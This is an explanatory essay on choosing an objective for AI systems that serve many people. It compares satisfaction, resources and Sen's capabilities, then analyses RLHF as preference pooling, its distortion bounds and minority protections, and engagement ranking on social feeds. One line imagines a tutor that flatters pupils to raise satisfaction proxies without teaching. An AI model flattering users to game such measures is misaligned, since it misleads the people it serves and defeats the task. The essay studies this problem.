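# Capabilities, resources or satisfaction as the objective for AI serving many people

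## What an AI system that serves many people could be asked to promote

Developers could have an AI system promote its users' satisfaction, resources or capabilities. Satisfaction is how far people get what they want, or how content they feel. Resources are means such as money, time, information or computing power. Capabilities are what people are really able to do and be. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about which of these a society should use to judge who is badly off. Developers of AI systems face the same question when they choose an objective, meaning what they build, train or judge a system to increase.

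People who build an AI system for many users can't easily avoid weighing benefits to some against benefits to others, because users differ. A video recommender ranks clips both for viewers who want to relax and for viewers who want to learn a trade. A school tutor has limited hours for pupils who learn at different speeds. A general assistant answers both novices and experts, and a change that makes its answers clearer to novices may make them tedious for experts. Anyone who prefers one version of such a system to another has made this kind of trade-off, whether or not they wrote down the weights. Suppose a company keeps whichever version of its assistant earns the highest average user rating. A one-point increase raises the average by the same amount whether it comes from a delighted user or a struggling one. The company has treated approval as the benefit and counted every point equally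 across people, possibly without discussing either choice.

### Measure and rule

Choosing an objective for many people means choosing a measure, which is the kind of benefit to compare across people, and a rule for how that benefit should be spread. The rule might be to spread it equally, to make the total as large as possible, or to bring everyone up to some minimum. Another rule, maximin, is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. In symbols, the objective for n people has the form W(b₁, …, bₙ), where each b is one person's benefit on the chosen measure and W depends on the rule. For example, W is the sum of the b's if the rule is to maximize the total, and the smallest b if the rule is maximin.

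Robeyns (2011), in *The Capability Approach*, likens a theory of distributive justice to an engine in which the measure is only one module, and warns against comparing whole theories by that module alone. Favouring capabilities as the measure does not commit someone to any position on equality. When the economist Amartya Sen brought capabilities into the debate in *Equality of What?* (1979), he noted that one could equalise an index of basic capabilities, give priority to whoever scores lowest on it, or add it up the way utilitarians add up utility.

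Researchers in fair machine learning, the field that tries to reduce bias in automated decisions, have often combined the choice of what to measure and the choice of how to distribute it into a single "fairness metric", as *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (2020) observes. Equal predictive accuracy, for example, combines a measure, accuracy, with a rule, equality. A critic might think that accuracy is the wrong thing to equalise, or might object to equality itself, since a developer can achieve it by making predictions worse for the group that the system serves best. These objections call for different fixes. Some later work separates the two choices. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defines a "distributive pattern" that leaves open what is to be distributed, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) pairs a capability-inspired metric of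 human power with a separate choice of how to aggregate it across people and over time.

### What each measure compares

Satisfaction can mean either how far the world matches a person's preferences or how content the person feels. A patient whose doctors conceal a failed operation may feel content even though one of their strongest preferences is unmet. Welfarism, the view that states of affairs should be ranked only by people's levels of welfare, usually relies on one of these two meanings.

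Either way, comparing satisfaction between people is difficult because no one can observe it on a common scale. The economist Lionel Robbins concluded in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that evidence alone cannot settle such comparisons but denies that they are impossible, since people can settle them by adding an assumption, such as a fixed connection between welfare and some observable proxy. Another approach is to score each person's best outcome as 1 and worst as 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* questions whether this is fair, since it would equate a modest person's contentment with cheap food and the contentment of someone whom only caviar satisfies. The comparisons needed also depend on the rule, since maximising a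 total requires comparing gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing levels.

Resources are much easier to compare than satisfaction, since anyone can count dollars or hours. John Rawls's primary goods, the version that machine-learning researchers have mostly borrowed, also include rights, liberties, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect. Sen objected that a list of goods leaves out what the goods do for people. Utility measures an effect on people, but only their mental reaction to what they have. Sen proposed looking at what a person can do with the goods.

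A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as reading, being healthy or taking part in public life. A capability set contains all the combinations of functionings that a person could really achieve, whether or not the person chooses them. Combinations matter because someone may be able to hold a job or care for a sick parent, but not both. Unchosen options matter because a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. A legal right alone is not enough to make a functioning achievable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has every legal right to vote but has no transport to the nearest voting station, 200 kilometres away.

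A conversion factor is a personal or social condition that determines how much functioning someone gets from a given resource. Capability theorists usually also count features of the physical environment, such as malaria or bad roads. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses Sen's example of a bicycle, which gives most owners mobility but gives none to a person without legs. If this person is delighted with the bicycle, neither a count of resources nor a report of satisfaction shows a disadvantage, but the person still has no transport.

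An adaptive preference is a preference or contentment that has adjusted to poor options. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, Elster (2016) recalls the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On a utilitarian count, the fox loses nothing by going without them. But the fox dislikes the grapes only because they are out of reach, so it is odd to use that dislike to justify withholding them. Sen was concerned with people in lasting poverty who have learned to want little. Their reports of contentment may be sincere and still be a poor guide to what they lack.

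The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to overuse. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter by Robeyns, relays the philosopher Serene Khader's warnings that outsiders may mistake a real constraint for a state of mind, fail to recognise a sensible trade-off, or miss an unfamiliar form of flourishing. The evidence on how common adaptation is remains mixed. One study that Robeyns cites, of people born in Britain in 1970, found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so.

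### One tutor and three learners

In June 2026, the UK government chose six companies to develop AI tutoring tools for schools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the education department hopes to help disadvantaged pupils. A small invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure.

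A city has 12 hours of AI tutoring to divide among Ana, Ben and Chen. Ana learns one skill an hour and reports one point of satisfaction an hour, up to a maximum of 10. Ben learns half a skill and reports half a point an hour, because the tutor works badly with his screen reader, software that reads a display aloud. Chen learns as fast as Ana but expects little, so he reports five points an hour and reaches the maximum of 10 after two hours. Satisfaction here means reported contentment. The number of skills is a simplified measure of capability, since a real capability set would include what the learners could do with those skills and what they could have learned but chose not to.

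| What the city aims for | Hours (Ana, Ben, Chen) | Skills | Satisfaction points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total satisfaction | 10, 0, 2 | 10, 0, 2 | 10, 0, 10 |
| Equal satisfaction | 3.75, 7.5, 0.75 | 3.75, 3.75, 0.75 | 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 |
| Equal resources | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 4 | 4, 2, 10 |
| Equal capability | 3, 6, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 10 |

To get the largest total, the city sends each hour wherever it adds the most points. Chen gets the first two hours, which add 5 points each. Ana gets the remaining ten, which add one point each. Ben gets none, because an hour with Ben adds only half a point. Sen described the same pattern with income. If a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income, a utilitarian dividing a fixed sum gives the disabled person less money, on top of the existing disadvantage. Sen added that this need not happen. If Ben had been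 slow to reach contentment overall but had gained a lot from an extra hour, the same rule would have favoured Ben.

Equalizing satisfaction lets Ben catch up with Ana but gives Chen little time. To reach s points, Ana needs s hours, Ben needs 2s and Chen needs s/5, so 3.2s = 12 and s = 3.75. Ana receives 3.75 hours, Ben 7.5 hours and Chen 45 minutes. Chen leaves with three-quarters of a skill only because Chen is easy to please. The result also depends on taking Chen's points at face value. If the city decided that a point from Chen means half as much as a point from Ana, the division would change to about 3.5 hours for Ana, 7.1 for Ben and 1.4 for Chen, although nothing about the learners had changed.

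Under equal resources, Ana and Chen end up with the same number of skills, and Ben ends up with half as many. Under equal capability, Ben gets twice as many hours as each of the others to make up for the slower rate, so Ana and Chen each lose an hour and a skill.

These three allocations apply the same rule, equality, to different measures. Maximin would select the same three, given that the city uses all its hours. But choosing a measure doesn't by itself guarantee anyone a share. If the city maximised the total number of skills, it could divide the hours between Ana and Chen in any proportion, reach 12 skills and leave Ben with none.

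Ben's rate of learning depends partly on the tutor. Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision users of generative AI, described unlabelled prompt fields, unclear buttons and broken copy-and-paste. One participant could hear an answer through a screen reader but could not find it on the page to copy it. Blind and low-vision software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) benefited from AI tools but took longer to detect and correct the tools' errors. The users in *More Than Just Access* also said that accessibility had improved significantly over time. If the city's supplier fixed the interface so that Ben learned a skill an hour, equal hours would give each learner four skills, and equalising resources and equalising capability would lead to the same division of hours. This fits Robeyns's more general point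 that resources are a reliable stand-in for capabilities only where people are equally able to convert one into the other.

### Where the positions part

Much of the practical disagreement starts with proxies, the quantities developers measure in place of what they care about. The city has only the points Chen reports as a measure of Chen's satisfaction, and a company might have only minutes of use or return visits. A tutor that flatters its pupils could raise all of these measures without teaching anything. Defenders of satisfaction can answer that this is a reason to find better proxies, and that test scores have flaws too.

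The three objectives also differ in how easily they can be measured. Hours are easy to publish and check. Capabilities are harder to measure because they include options that nobody took up. Once pupils study different things, someone also has to decide how to weigh reading against arithmetic, a problem that Sen called serious. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* describes a tension between sensitivity to people's circumstances and publicity, which means that everyone can understand and verify the measure. The example assumes honest reports, which leaves out an incentive problem. Under equal satisfaction, Chen could gain hours by claiming to be miserable, and under equal capability, any pupil could gain them by deliberately doing badly on a test.

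How much people differ in converting resources into capabilities is partly an empirical question. If few people were in Ben's position, a city might reasonably give everyone the same access and handle the exceptions separately. Sen held that such differences are widespread and arise from health, age, climate and working conditions as well as disability. *The AI Quagmire* (2026), a report from the American Foundation for the Blind, gives at least some reason to think this is true of AI tools, since it lists inaccessible design among the risks that AI brings to people with disabilities.

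The system could also change what people want. Good teaching might lead Chen to expect more, so Chen's satisfaction could fall even as Chen's skills grow, and a satisfaction measure would count that as a loss. The same measure would show a gain if the tutor taught Ana to expect less.

The last question is who has the authority to decide that Chen's contentment is not enough. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as the target for AI and proposes a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, but it leaves open who sets that floor. In New York City, the elected mayor and the appointed schools chancellor used such authority in September 2026 to announce a moratorium on student-facing generative AI, which affects nearly 600,000 pupils (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). The moratorium lasts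 one year and covers AI tutoring through eighth grade, but pupils with disabilities and pupils learning English may still use assistive technology (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). A real pupil like Ben might therefore keep some tools that pupils like Ana and Chen would lose.

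## The case for satisfying people's preferences

Defenders of preference satisfaction would let each person decide what counts as a benefit to them. Satisfaction here means that a person's preferences are met, whether or not the person feels content. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The argument applies with some force to a company that has never met its users. Someone who asks an assistant for a two-line answer might be an expert, or tired, or about to board a train, and the assistant can give one without the developer knowing which.

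Developers who go by preferences also don't have to draw up an official list of goods. Each pupil, rather than the city, would decide how to weigh reading against arithmetic. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle, that the final test of what is good for a person is what that person wants, preference autonomy.

Another argument is that an official who cares about something besides preferences can end up choosing an option that everyone likes less. Suppose the official ranks tutoring scheme X above scheme Y even though every pupil likes them equally. If Y then improves very slightly for every pupil, all of them will prefer Y, but an official whose ranking doesn't jump at tiny changes will still choose X. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a general version of this in 2001. A defender of capabilities can reply that unanimous preferences should sometimes be overridden, for example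 when everyone has adapted to poor options, but the official must then tell every pupil that they are wrong about their own life.

Harsanyi also offered a rule for combining people's preferences. His 1955 theorem mainly assumes that society's choices under risk obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, though the theorem doesn't specify the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify adding up utilities.

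Finally, preferences are easy to collect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. A developer can show someone two answers and record which one they choose.

### From clicks to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn such clicks into behaviour. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, has it write two answers to the same prompt, and asks a person which is better. After collecting many comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

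P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. An answer should win 73 percent of the time if it scores one point higher and 88 percent of the time if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has compared.

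In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(s·r), where r is the answer's score and s is the strength of the optimisation. When s is large, even small differences in score greatly change how likely the model is to give each answer.

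The formula assumes that each answer has one true quality, which annotators perceive with some noise. If annotators want different things, the same calculation settles their disagreement, so the developer has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

### Sixty users and forty users

Suppose 100 people use an assistant that can explain things in style A or style B. Sixty of them gain 1 unit from A and nothing from B. The other 40 gain 5 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the style they gain from, A wins 60 percent of comparisons, and the reward model scores A higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41 points. If the assistant originally used both styles equally often, optimisation makes it use A 60 percent of the time at strength 1 and 98 percent of the time at strength 10.

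| What the assistant does | Benefit to each of the 60 | Benefit to each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Always B | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| A in 60 percent of answers | 0.6 | 2 | 116 |
| A in five answers out of six | 0.83 | 0.83 | 83 |
| Each person's own style | 1 | 5 | 260 |

If everyone must get the same treatment, B gives the largest total benefit, but 60 people get nothing. Under maximin, the assistant would use a mixture with A in five answers out of six, because both groups then expect the same benefit. If the assistant can tell its users apart, it can give each person the style they prefer, which produces a higher total and a higher minimum than any mixture.

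The case for B depends on the claim that 5 units for one person outweigh 1 unit for another. If the developer scored each person's best style as 1 and worst as 0, A would win by 60 to 40. People who doubt that strengths of preference can be compared might therefore welcome a method that gives each person one vote. This is a respectable position about fairness, and a developer who pools comparisons has adopted it.

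### What pooling does with disagreement

With two options, pooling comparisons amounts to majority voting. With more options, it behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats the other answers in the pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for cases with "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model, such as who is choosing. They proved that the reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda counts if data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give any answer any score.

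This makes the result depend on which styles are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds a third style, C. The 60 people rank the styles A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons against each rival. B wins only 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, so it averages 70 percent and beats A. Adding C makes B win instead of A, even though nobody prefers C to B and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In this example the change happens to raise the total benefit, but the rule isn't designed to do that.

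Language models make this problem worse because they write many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe how these copies can shift the scores of other answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer then has to define when two answers are alike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training, the assistant mentions the grants less often. The majority benefits slightly, but the students who need the money lose a lot. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average utility from comparisons alone. But they found that pooling does give the right ranking if people's deviations from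 the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. They also warn that counting the intensity of preferences in full could let a few people with extreme preferences dominate.

Because real reward models are less flexible than the Borda theorem assumes, they can contradict even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and co-authors showing that when a reward model computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed features, it can score one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. Preference training can therefore violate the unanimity principle that helps to justify it. The result proves that this failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

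### How much benefit comparisons can lose

People don't always pick the option they gain more from. Comparisons reflect strength of preference only if people with weak preferences are inconsistent in this way. Suppose the users of styles A and B choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their units of benefit as the scores. The 60 people with little at stake pick A only 73 percent of the time, while the other 40 pick B more than 99 percent of the time. B now wins 56 percent of all comparisons. If the 60 chose more consistently and picked A more than about five times in six, A would win again.

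Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this idea to work out how far preference training can fall short of the best average welfare. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained system delivers, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably choices follow them. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

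(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. At β = 1, where someone picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 73 percent of the time, this minimum is 1.08. At β = 5, where the figure is 99 percent, the minimum is about 2.5, so a system could deliver only two-fifths of the achievable benefit.

The proof balances a small group that cares a lot against a large group that cares a little, so that either option is equally likely to be chosen in every comparison. In the example, if choices follow the formula, this happens when about 32 people like B and 68 like A. B would then provide 160 units and A would provide 68, but the comparisons would not show this difference.

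RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher than the theoretical minimum. Without a limit on drift from the original model, it grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². With a limit, it can grow exponentially in β, because the reward model may fit the answers people compared most often but misjudge the few that the limit still allows the assistant to choose between.

Gölz and his co-authors found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum exactly. Without using scores, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. This protects against the worst case, but it would not help the 40 people who like B. If everyone chooses consistently, A beats any mix that includes B, so Nash learning would always use A.

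Work from 2026 is more favourable to RLHF. Gölz and colleagues had left open what happens when developers draw the compared answers from the original model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports that Oko and co-authors have since shown that, in that case, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β if the developer caps the learned scores before optimising.

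Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a model fitted to pooled comparisons gives everyone the same expected welfare as a model that answers each question by picking a random annotator and following that person's choice. They assume that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that the same kinds of question come up in training and in use. In the example, picking annotators at random corresponds to the assistant that uses A in 60 percent of its answers and produces 116 units.

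The random-annotator result also affects annotators' incentive to be honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. If the system follows a randomly chosen person, nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when they are chosen, and the truth then serves them best. The incentive to lie returns when a developer optimises harder, so that the assistant always gives the top-scoring answer.

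### Protecting the people whom pooling serves worst

A developer who worries about minorities can change the rule for combining preferences and keep preferences as the measure. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began by measuring the problem. They had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes and trained one reward model on both. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70.4 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent. They also proved a lower bound on how far a single reward model must fall short for a given group, which rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences get more distinctive.

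Their remedy groups annotators by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. Each training step updates the assistant to favour the group with the lowest expected reward. In one test, the resulting answers beat the original model's 57.5 percent of the time by the first group's standards and 60 percent by the second's. Ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data achieved 55.1 and 45.1 percent. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so the percentages reflect the preferences of simulated people.

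Bradley-Terry scores can't establish which group is worst off, as maximin requires, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every score for one group changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group looks worst off. Anyone who trains for the worst-served group needs some other basis for setting each group's zero point.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prefer to maximise total utility subject to a floor for each person, such as the utility that person would get if the system chose at random. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 real annotators of language-model answers. Without floors, some annotators did worse than under random choice, both under RLHF and when the system maximised total utility. Floors prevented these losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet accounted for the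 drop.

Treating groups separately can avoid much of this conflict. Brodkey and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns one policy for many overlapping groups and can serve each group differently. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, giving it only one simulated comparison per person. Distortion (lower is better) for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group fared worse under Nash learning than under random choice.

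The algorithm has to know which group each person belongs to, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Groups also cannot be treated separately where people must share one outcome, such as a rule for allocating kidneys. Developers have not yet settled on any of these methods, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work linking social choice to worst-group training and Nash learning is still in preprint.

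### Whether preferences are the right target

A better voting rule helps little if preferences are the wrong thing to count. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) attack four assumptions they call "preferentist". The assumptions are that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

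The central objection in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choice, and may have no single scale for weighing a friendship against a promotion. In annotation, someone who marks an answer as more harmful is applying a particular norm, but the reward model treats this judgement as an overall preference. The paper proposes that each system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. On this view, a tutoring system should meet the standards of good tutoring even when a pupil would prefer to be given the answers.

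*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference data mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. People who put career ahead of relationships produce the same data whether ambition or social pressure motivates them. The problem is worst when developers infer preferences from behaviour such as scrolling. A system can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. Rankings also leave out people's reasons, so two communities that disagree about free speech appear to differ only in taste, even though each has arguments the other could answer.

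"Thick models of value" have enough structure to separate lasting values from passing wants. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. Their proponents acknowledge that the models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

A preference theorist can accept most of these examples and still keep preferences as the target. Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, after careful reasoning and in a calm state of mind. An addict's craving, or a career choice made under pressure, could easily fail this test. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy.

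Edelman and colleagues respond that notions like "full information" bring in judgements about what is good from outside the theory. This is true of Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, which rests on a moral standard that the sadist may reject. The objection is less convincing when people correct their own preferences. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes is making the judgement himself, without relying on an official list of goods. The rival proposal also relies on something close to considered preferences, because people who negotiate the standards for a good tutor have to draw on what they want from one.

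The loss of intensity may be easier to repair. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about a population's mix of preferences to optimise any welfare function. The time someone takes to choose also provides information about intensity. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) introduces a way to measure intensity through willingness to pay, although a rich person can offer more for a trivial improvement than a poor person can for an important one. People may exaggerate if asked directly how much they care. If the 60 people who like style A each claimed to gain 4 units instead of 1, A's total would rise to 240, and a developer who believed them would take B away from the 40 people who gain the most.

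## Engagement and approval as stand-ins for satisfaction

Large platforms rely mostly on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. People have less reason to fake their clicks than their answers to a developer's questions. Chatbot companies also collect approval, such as a thumbs-up on an answer. Both are easy-to-collect proxies for satisfaction. Evidence from social media and chatbots suggests that companies that follow these proxies often don't give people what they want, although they can plausibly claim to because both proxies come from users' own choices. It is less clear whether the fault lies with the proxies or with satisfaction as a target.

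### How engagement ranking works

A feed has room for only a few of the posts a user could see. To choose among them, the platform trains a model on past behaviour and uses it to predict how likely this user is to react to each post in various ways. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(long view) + …

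In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used ten such predictions, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The predictions included whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it, watch its video or spend at least two minutes on it.

The weights a feed gives to likes and replies can change which post it shows first. Twitter, now called X, released the code for its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores 0.10. An insulting political post with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent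 chance of a reply scores 0.21, so it ranks above the photo even though the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it.

The weights partly make up for how rarely people reply, so they don't mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes. But replies already counted for far more than likes in the code released in 2023, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Formulas of this kind give furious and friendly replies the same weight.

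Designers had a reason to treat these scores as a measure of welfare. Economists often assume that people's choices reveal their preferences. If so, someone who watches a second video wanted to watch it, and the platform served them well by offering it. Engagement ranking would then respect what Harsanyi called preference autonomy.

### A benevolent platform that goes wrong

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) sets aside the common complaint that platforms put advertising revenue ahead of their users, and considers a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. Such a platform can still fail if it treats engagement as evidence of satisfaction. A kind host can make the same mistake by refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it, even though some of them wish the host would take it away.

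Their model splits a user into a reflective self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item, such as a post or video, while the reflective self still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
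- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide to stop.

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1−q) items. Impulse then adds another p/(1−p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. This leads to two formulas:

items per visit = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net benefit per visit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

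Take q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1. About five items are worth having, and without any impulse they would bring a net benefit of 5. The results change as the platform makes its content harder to put down:

| Chance that impulse continues the session (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 more than doubles the length of a session and turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 4. The platform sees only the longer session. It could also have reached ten items per visit by offering content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. With q = 0.9 and no impulse, a visit again lasts ten items on average, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 0. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these it has done.

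The last row of the table describes a visit that a foresighted user would never make. In the model, the reflective self can't always end a session, but it decides whether to start one. At p = 0.9 it expects to lose 4 units, so it stays away, and Kleinberg and colleagues set both session length and benefit to zero. If a platform kept raising p, sessions would grow steadily to ten items, and then the user would quit. Engagement peaks just before the user quits, when they get no benefit from a visit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this holds in general when the platform changes only p.

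A user who predicts visits correctly therefore never loses on average. At worst, engagement ranking takes away their whole benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier, roughly as one would expect if the benefit were close to zero. People would keep losing 4 units per visit only if they misjudged their visits or opened the app on impulse. Opening it on impulse seems fairly common, but the model leaves it out.

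Impulsive appeal isn't always bad for people. Suppose more gripping items are also better, so that v rises from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user's net benefit then peaks at 6.5 when p is about 0.55, compared with 5 with no impulse. But a platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where visits last more than 14 items and the net benefit is again zero.

One could object that the model assumes its conclusion by counting only the reflective self. Someone who stays up watching comedy may enjoy it and feel guilty later only because of what other people think. Kleinberg and colleagues take the long-run self's point of view as a premise, which a record of clicks could not confirm. Their narrower point doesn't depend on that premise. When the two selves disagree, behaviour shows only which one prevailed, not which one was right. A browser plug-in that worked only for the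 user would face the same problem if it had only behaviour to go on, although Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a small amount of extra data could help.

### Choosing something and valuing it

Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse, because it records whether people chose something, not how much they valued it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items at a time. In the model, everyone moderately likes popular items, while most people slightly dislike niche items and a few love them. If 1 percent of users love niche items, they value them at 99 units and everyone else values them at −1.

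When niche fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing no niche items. Besbes and colleagues compared this with a policy that offers each new user one popular and one niche item, then drops the niche items for users who don't seem to want them. For a patient platform, the mixed policy reduced engagement by only 0.12 percent and raised average utility by 53 percent. For a platform that counted only immediate engagement, the same policy would reduce engagement by 10.6 percent and raise average utility by 29 percent.

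Almost all of this gain goes to a very small group, so the result depends on comparing how strong different people's preferences are, as the case for style B does. But here the platform gives up very little to help the minority and never has to measure anyone's utility.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested engagement ranking on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a shuffled order.

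Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more hostile tweets than the chronological list did. Anger was higher by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the chronological list differed from one another), or 0.75 for political tweets alone. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies was higher by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the tweets Twitter had picked, participants felt worse about their political opponents. They also felt angrier and, to a smaller degree, happier.

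Participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Twitter's engagement ranking did only slightly better than the chronological list over all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and did worse on political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. A company that judged the ranking by time spent would have seen a clear success and missed that users were less satisfied with the political tweets it selected.

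The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's, but they were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They had fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side but about as many attacking the other side.

This result complicates the idea that people's reflective choices are wise and their impulsive ones biased. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and co-authors, who found that engagement ranking showed people more content from their own racial or religious group and that ranking by stated preferences reduced this effect. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own racial or religious group. The harm may also be avoidable. When Milli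 and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility towards the other side fell sharply and people didn't see more of their own side.

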